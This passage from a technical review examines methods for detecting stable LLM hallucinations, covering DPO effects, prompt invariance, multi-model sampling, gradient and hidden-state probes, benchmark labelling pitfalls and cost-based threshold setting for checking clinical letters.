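Δ measures how much more the model favours the better answer over the worse one than it did before DPO, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training keeps pushing the model to widen the gap, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify choosing one answer over the other. This push weakens quickly as Δ grows. It is proportional to σ(−β × Δ), which is 0.5 when β × Δ is 0 and 0.007 when β × Δ is 5.

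Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the gap while training Mistral-7B. After eight passes through the training data, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than the ordinary version's 2,409. After one pass, it made 1,591, only 2% fewer than the ordinary version's 1,630. The cap mattered mainly when training was unusually long, so this is weak evidence that the unlimited gap explains the errors of ordinary models. Supervised fine-tuning had also quadrupled the Llama model's confident errors before DPO began.

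They also conclude that changes to the weights, rather than the chat format of the prompt, account for most of the increase. Their counts don't support this for two of the three models. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model. After tuning, it made 637 when prompted with its chat format and 108 when prompted without it. Removing the format thus eliminated 85% of the increase, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. A tester should therefore measure stability with the prompt format the finished system uses.

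Post-training probably makes stable errors more common, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's figures are inconsistent about whether tuning lowered or raised accuracy, and its main comparison covers only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Stability across prompts

Resampling repeats one prompt, while *Rethinking Hallucinations* measures how answers hold up across several. The study covers 16 open models and eight benchmarks, and defines

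ambiguity = questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers ÷ all questions

A single differing answer makes a question ambiguous, so using more prompts tends to make more questions ambiguous. The study also measures the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to a question, and counts the question as stable if that chance is at least 0.8. A question can be both ambiguous and stable. For example, if nine of ten prompts lead to one answer and the tenth to another, 36 of the 45 pairs of prompts agree, which is exactly 0.8.

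Overall accuracy can hide these differences. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but their ambiguity was 61% and 31% respectively. An invariance test would probably catch more of Llama2-13B-Chat's errors. In a question about a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The base version of Llama3-8B changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options.

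Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly stable. Ambiguity there was 17–23% for the largest model in each of six families, compared with 31–61% on Med-HALT. This makes sense if models learned TruthfulQA's misconceptions from their training data but guessed at the medical questions. However, the researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT and only the worked examples on TruthfulQA, which may explain some of the difference.

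The researchers also tested whether detectors respond to correctness or to consistency, using four simple detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each model, they averaged a detector's scores over correct answers and over incorrect ones, then tested whether the two averages differed across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The difference between stable and unstable answers was significant (p < 0.05) in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in 6, none of them on TruthfulQA.

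This fits the idea that such detectors mainly measure consistency, but it doesn't show how well they sort individual answers, because a difference in averages can be statistically significant and still be too small to use. The version of SelfCheckGPT was an exception to the pattern on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, where it separated correct from incorrect answers more clearly.

When the researchers let the models search Wikipedia, errors became less common overall, but some stable errors became unstable because the search returned different documents for different wordings. This variation can expose a hidden error, but a failed search can also change a correct answer. A tester can record the retrieved passages to see whether the model or the search caused the change, then repeat the test with fixed passages to isolate the model. The search method in this study matched words,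 so a system that searches by meaning may be less sensitive to wording.

All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models, which ranged from GPT-J to Llama 3, are several years old. The rates may be quite different for current models that write free text.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, an error can become stable because of what the model has already written. Once a summary states that the woman takes metformin, a later sentence about reviewing her metformin dose follows naturally. If the tester resamples the later sentence with the earlier text in place, the model is likely to mention metformin again.

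In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) split long answers into claims and used Claude with web search to check them. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size and stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim. That restriction reduces the influence of difficult topics, though some parts of an answer may still be harder than others.

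The larger models were more accurate, despite the paper's title. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the largest model did better in both situations. The smallest model's ratio also couldn't exceed 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74), because a rate can't exceed 100%.

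The more important result for detection is that semantic entropy was lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another one.

| Qwen3 model | First unsupported claim in a run | Unsupported claims that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.365 (763 claims) | 0.264 (4,588 claims) |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 (737) | 0.204 (2,754) |
| 4 billion | 0.306 (708) | 0.203 (2,110) |
| 8 billion | 0.255 (650) | 0.167 (1,448) |

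A threshold that catches the first error may therefore miss later ones, which made up most of the errors for every model. The table doesn't show how much detection gets worse, because entropy may also fall on supported claims later in an answer. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to future work.

Farquhar and colleagues' claim-by-claim procedure keeps the preceding passage in the context, so an earlier error can influence the model's answers. Asking about each claim in a new conversation, without the earlier text, should reduce this influence.

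### Asking other models

SAC3 uses a second model to catch errors that the first always repeats, and other studies have tried the same idea. Chakrabarti compared smaller models' token probabilities with those of a larger model. After the first unsupported claim in an answer, a smaller model's own uncertainty halved within one token, while its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. The larger model therefore still provided a signal after the smaller one had become confident again.

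In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs only the text of the answers. They divide a fixed number of samples equally among several models, pool the answers and compute the semantic entropy of the pool. If one model answers "Saskatoon" 20 times and another answers "Regina" 20 times, each model's answers have an entropy of zero, but the pool has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

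They tested teams drawn from 15 open models on 11 sets of multiple-choice and maths questions, usually with 40 answers per question. The best results came from 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities. On average, their AUROC was 1.8% higher than the team's best member achieved alone with the same number of samples, and 5.6% higher than its middle member achieved. These gains are relative, so 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.800 to about 0.814. The main benefit may be not having to know in advance which model is best.

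Adding a weak model to the team can make detection worse, because a weak model often disagrees with correct answers. In the formula, the team lowers s but also t. Among teams whose members were similar in ability but not necessarily strong, only 68% had a higher AUROC than their best member, compared with 92% of the strong, well-matched teams.

The method still misses errors that all the models share, a particular risk with popular misconceptions and mistakes in common training data. If three models in a team of four repeat the same error, the pool's entropy is above zero, but its majority answer is wrong. Till and colleagues acknowledge that a group can outvote the one model that gets an obscure fact right. Their AUROC is for the team's majority answer, so it doesn't directly measure how well the pool would check an answer one model has already given.

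### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues, who measured the 12% rate on SQuAD, tried to make stable errors vary. They paired each training question with several wordings of the same answer, so that the model learned to vary its language without changing the meaning. They also tried DPO, with a set of varied wordings as the better response and near copies as the worse one. They hoped that a model would keep the same meaning when it knew the answer and give different answers when it didn't.

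The results partly support this. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, varied fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to 0.749 on SQuAD and from 0.778 to 0.807 on TriviaQA. But ordinary fine-tuning sometimes helped nearly as much. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.732 to 0.803, compared with 0.805 for varied fine-tuning. Varied fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in seven of nine comparisons.

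Many errors still went undetected. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Varied fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while DPO alone left it almost unchanged or slightly higher.

Capping the DPO gap may also help detection. In Huang and colleagues' tests on confident answers, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.508 after ordinary DPO and 0.658 after the capped version. Both approaches require access to the model's training, which users of hosted models rarely have.

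### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to the model's weights can disturb its internal calculations instead of its prompt. Chakrabarti cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who exposed variation in a model's output by adding noise to its hidden activations. If the tester checks only whether the answer changes, this is another invariance test, and an error that stays the same despite the noise will still pass.

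*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* therefore adds noise but measures something other than the answer. The idea is that many different texts support a fact the model has learned well, while a stable error depends on a narrower memorised pattern and should be more fragile. The method has four steps:

1. Generate an answer and pick out the main name in it, such as a person or place.
2. Treat that name as correct and calculate the gradient g. The gradient shows how small changes to the weights would affect the name's probability. The method uses only the weights in the last main block of the network.
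3. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, and calculate a second gradient, g′.
4. Multiply the size of the first gradient by the change in direction: score = |g| × (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′). A high score is the alarm.

To test this on stable errors, the researchers sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept only the questions whose answers were highly consistent. The table gives the AUROC on those questions. The best rival is the highest-scoring of six other methods, including semantic entropy.

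| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

The gradient method came first every time, but the margin was large only on SQuAD. Semantic entropy would have scored 0.5 if none of these answers had varied, so the selection evidently included some that did. This made the test easier than one limited to completely stable answers.

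The method works best on answers that contain a name, and it doesn't suit long reasoning or code. It may also wrongly flag obscure facts, because a model may have memorised them as narrowly as false claims. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were concentrated on less popular subjects, so false alarms may be most common on those subjects, where a detector is most needed.

Another option is to train a classifier on the model's hidden states, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. For Mistral-7B after DPO, the AUROC ranged from 0.735 to 0.804 depending on the layer. The model's internal state therefore carries information about errors that its repeated answers do not. These classifiers need labelled examples as well as the model's weights. They may also do worse on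 new subjects, because they were tested on questions from the same datasets they were trained on.

Token probabilities offer a simpler signal. Even among answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, the exact value separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral-7B and 0.723 for Qwen3-8B. Discarding the least probable fifth of these answers raised accuracy modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

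### Bringing in outside evidence

A dependence test may still flag an answer that never varies, such as the metformin sentence, but the test needs a source. If the question was asked without one, the tester has to find one.

Showing the same model the source and asking again only partly solves the problem. Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the correct evidence for its confident errors. The model corrected about 68% of them, but the researchers estimate that 10.7 percentage points of that came from the change of format rather than the evidence. (The percentages fit a total of 1,273 errors, although the paper states 1,404.) The other 32% stayed wrong, so a tester who flagged only changed answers would miss them.

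A trained verifier or a person can instead compare the original answer directly with the evidence, which is safer because it doesn't rely on the model to correct itself. The comparison can still fail if the search finds the wrong passage, the verifier misreads the right one, or the source contains the same error.

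## Measuring a detector and setting its threshold

The AUROC figures in the earlier sections are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on other material. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that benchmarks differ in where the outputs come from, which failures count as hallucination, and whether the labels apply to words, sentences or whole answers. A hospital that wants to check AI-written letters therefore has to test the detector on its own letters.

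### A test on one's own material

1. Collect outputs from the finished system, with its real prompt and settings, and have people label each sentence. Decide beforehand whether the label means grounded or factual. Two people should label some of the same sentences independently, to show how far the labels depend on the person. The number of errors matters more than the number of sentences. At the rate of 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, it takes about 3,400 sentences to find 50 errors.
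2. Divide the material into a tuning part and a test part, and keep everything from one source together. All sentences from one letter belong on the same side, as do all answers to one question. Otherwise a trained detector can score well by recognising a letter it has already seen.
3. Score some cheap baselines on the same outputs, at least answer length and perplexity (how improbable the model found its own wording).
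4. Give every method the same number of model calls, as Till and colleagues did. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists length and perplexity as needing one pass through the model, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need one per sample.
5. Report an interval with every score. The usual method is the bootstrap. Draw letters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test part, and recompute the score. Repeat this a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two detectors, compute their difference on each draw.

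Intervals are often wide. If a detector catches 30 of 50 errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

The baselines can be hard to beat. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, reusing the same five samples for every method that needed samples. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering.

| Model | Perplexity (one answer) | SelfCheckGPT, entailment (five samples) | Semantic entropy (five samples) |
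|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.666 | 0.626 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.672 | 0.629 | 0.587 |

Perplexity outperformed semantic entropy for all four models and used a fraction of the compute. Semantic entropy might have done better with ten samples. The ranking also changes with the task. On science problems with Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy scored 0.623 and perplexity 0.553.

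### Labels that reward long answers

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often have a program compare each answer with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Regina" and the model writes "The capital of Saskatchewan is Regina". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so

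ROUGE-L = 2 × (1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29

With a cut-off of 0.3, which several studies use, the program labels this correct answer a hallucination. Any detector that gives higher scores to longer answers will then seem to have found an error.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect by relabelling the same answers with GPT-4o mini as a judge. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper reports the first fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the fall is 31%. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, both detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, so ROUGE doesn't always inflate a detector's score.

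Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain that labelling errors do the most damage when they are correlated with the detector's scores. Errors unrelated to the scores pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no method. If a property such as length affects both the labelling errors and the scores, some detectors will look better or worse than they are, and collecting more data won't correct this.

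One study tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers, and the ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Answer length alone did well under labels based on word overlap but came last under labels from model judges. *The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful, even with a judge's labels. For Mistral-7B, the length of one answer had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy from ten samples. Length may have helped there because the paper counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is often longer than a short answer. Since the studies disagree, a tester should measure the length baseline on their own data.

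LLM judges can also mislabel answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 short answers, 499 of which people had judged correct. When prompted to check whether the reference supported the whole answer, GPT-5.4 marked 381 of those 499 as hallucinated, usually because the answers added true details that the reference lacked. Prompting it to check factual correctness instead cut these false alarms to 76 but raised the number of missed errors from 4 to 47. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same change of prompt only reduced false alarms from 84 to 54.

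The first prompt would suit a summary of a hospital letter, where an added detail is a fault even if it is true. For either purpose, the tester should compare the judge's labels with a small set of human labels before relying on the judge. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector, because the judge and detector would then tend to make the same mistakes.

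### Benchmarks with shortcuts

The way a benchmark presents its answers can also reveal which ones are hallucinated. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's internal states, on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A simple comparison of the words in the two answers, made without the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

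This comparison uses the reference answer, which a detector normally doesn't have, so the 0.98 doesn't prove that other detectors used the same shortcut. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers' own detector, a classifier trained on hidden states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual format. When the model wrote its own answers to the questions instead, the score fell to 0.62.

Their conclusion about RAGTruth is weaker. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results include a 0.39 and a 0.78. Scores on this dataset were also higher in other studies. Bouke's likelihood gap reached 0.745 on single sentences. Even the same detector can score very differently on this dataset in two studies. MIND, for example, scored 0.51 in *PARALLAX* and 0.63 to 0.84 in the tests by Li and colleagues, who had each model write new answers and GPT-4o mini label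 them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also used their own version of MIND.

According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which combines several human-labelled datasets, RAGTruth makes up so much of the combined data that detectors trained on RAGTruth have an advantage on the benchmark.

A tester can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the outputs alone, without the question or the source. If it predicts the labels well, a detector could also predict them from the wording. This can easily happen if someone wrote the errors for the test instead of collecting errors the system made.

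### Six methods under one protocol

*HalluScan* shows how much a comparison of methods depends on the mix of questions. Cherif ran six methods on the same 600 answers from small models, 200 for each of three datasets.

| Method | AUROC over all 600 answers |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own answer | 0.688 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.638 |
| Entailment | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 |
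| A language model as judge | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | 0.454 |

The error rates were 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These differences affect the pooled scores. A rule that ranked answers only by dataset, with TruthfulQA as most suspicious and ARC as least, would score about 0.91, higher than all six methods, even though it can't separate good answers from bad ones within any dataset. A tester should therefore report results for each type of material separately.

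However, separate results can rest on very few cases. Agreement among samples scored 0.932 on ARC, but only five of the 200 answers were wrong. Cherif gives an interval of 0.883 to 0.976, which is probably too narrow because resampling the same five errors can't account for how other errors might differ.

Cherif also reversed the scores of the last three methods after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so the retrieval method would have had an AUROC of 0.546 on the pooled answers without the reversal. A tester should use the tuning part to decide whether to reverse a score, and keep that decision for the test part.

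In Cherif's tests, thresholds tuned on one dataset did not work reliably on others. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC. Even the 0.82 is lower than the 0.85 that flagging every Natural Questions answer would give.

### How many flags are right

The error rate also determines how useful a flag is. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported. The detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the 950 supported sentences.

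| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 220 flags are right, or about 14%. In general, if p is the share of sentences that are unsupported, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of supported sentences that it flags,

share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

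At the 1.47% error rate from the clinical notes, about 4% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are.

Other summary scores can hide the difference too. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each, instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, one of these models, Perplexity Decider, had almost exactly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bad and good responses that a judge labels correctly) as GPT-6 Sol. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At these rates, Perplexity Decider would correctly flag about 34 of the 1,000 sentences and wrongly flag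 about 30, while GPT-6 Sol would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 274.

### Choosing the threshold

Which of those two is better depends on what a review and a missed error cost. Let r be the cost of reviewing one sentence and m the cost of letting an unsupported one through. If a sentence has probability q of being unsupported, passing it costs q × m on average. Reviewing it costs r, assuming that the reviewer always recognises the error. The review is therefore worth doing if

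q > r ÷ m

In the example, q is about 14% for flagged sentences and 2.6% for the others. Reviewing the flagged sentences is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing about 7 reviews (220 ÷ 30). If it is worse than doing 39 (780 ÷ 20), the remaining sentences are worth reviewing too. The table gives the total loss from reviews and missed errors under each policy for the 1,000 sentences, measured in reviews.

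| Cost of a missed error | Review nothing | Review the flags | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,220 | 1,000 |

The detector saves money only in the middle row. The last row is probably the most realistic for a wrong drug in a hospital letter, so a doctor should read everything.

To choose a threshold, the tester can try each possible value on the tuning part, count the flags and the missed errors, and keep the value that minimizes flags × r + missed errors × m. If the tuning part contains more errors than normal work does, the tester should first rescale the counts to the normal error rate. The tester should then check the chosen threshold once on the test part, because a threshold looks better on the data used to choose it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports such a difference for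 labels based on BERTScore. Their agreement with human labels for Llama-3-8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.387 with a threshold chosen on the same answers and 0.318 on held-out ones.

The tester shouldn't treat a detector's score as the probability q without checking that the two match. In *HalluScan*, answers with disagreement scores between 0.05 and 0.20 were wrong 39–69% of the time.

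### Why good answers raise alarms

Some false alarms come from the question rather than the answer. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, separate the spread of possible answers to a prompt from confidence in one particular answer. A wide spread can have several harmless causes:

- The question has more than one good answer. Asked to name a drug for type 2 diabetes, a model may answer "metformin" half the time and "gliclazide" the other half. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, although both answers are right. The tester can ask for a complete list instead, or flag only answers that contradict each other.
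- The task invites variety. Ten opening lines for a letter should differ, so the check should cover only the factual claims in them.
- The question is ambiguous. If a letter describes two hospital stays, "When did she go home?" has two correct answers. Naming the stay in the question removes the problem.

A tester should include such cases in the labelled set and record the false alarm rate for each kind. If one kind causes most of the false alarms, cases of that kind may need a different check or no check at all.

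Sampling noise is another cause. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps, injected text into some of the runs, and grouped the final texts by similarity. With larger injections, up to about 67% of runs ended in a different group from an untouched run of the same prompt. But pairs of untouched runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so the injection accounted for at most about 32 of those 67 percentage points.

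The 35% figure doesn't apply directly to factual questions, because small differences can build up over 30 steps of free writing, and two texts in different groups may both be accurate. But any test that changes the context needs the same kind of control, in which the tester repeats the input unchanged.

Suppose a tester rewords the diabetes question ten times and four of the answers differ from the original answer. If four answers also differ when the tester repeats the original wording ten times, there is no sign that the rewording had any effect. The original answer may still be unreliable, but resampling alone would have shown that.

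Kaplanski recommends subtracting this background rate before scoring. Subtracting the same average from every score changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC, so the tester has to measure the background separately for each question.

Small samples also create apparent differences. If a model splits evenly between two answers, two sets of 30 answers to the same prompt will differ by about 0.10 on average in total variation distance, and two sets of 10 by about 0.18. With 30 answers per set, the version of C3 based on this distance would therefore average 0.90 instead of 1 even if the added sentences had no effect.

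### Using the detector in stages

A context-consistency check works best as one part of a longer procedure:

1. Run a cheap check on everything. Resampling isn't always the cheapest choice, since ten samples mean paying for ten more answers. If a source document exists, a decision model may cost less. Liu and colleagues spent $0.09 on checking 2,675 responses with Perplexity Decider and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol. The likelihood gap is also much cheaper than a large judge.
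2. Send the flagged sentences to a stronger verifier, together with the source. If GPT-6 Sol's error rates on RAGTruth applied to the 220 flags in the example, about 28 correct flags and 55 false ones would remain, and 34% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. The verifier never sees the 20 errors that the first check passed, so the first threshold should be low enough to let few errors through.
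3. Audit a random sample of what the detector didn't flag. Stable errors make this necessary, since *From Tokens to Semantics* found that 39–99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, came with samples that all had the same meaning. The audit has to be fairly large. Finding no errors in 100 sentences shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and in the example it would happen about 6% of the time despite the 20 errors among the 780. The audited sentences can join the labelled set. The tester should repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the type of document changes.
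4. Leave the decision to a person wherever an error could cause harm. The reviewer needs the sentence and the relevant part of the source, because a score alone gives them nothing to check. *SHAM-Bench* warns that people may trust an imperfect detector too much, so the software shouldn't mark unflagged sentences as verified. For drugs, doses and allergies, someone should compare every sentence with the source, whether or not the detector flagged it.
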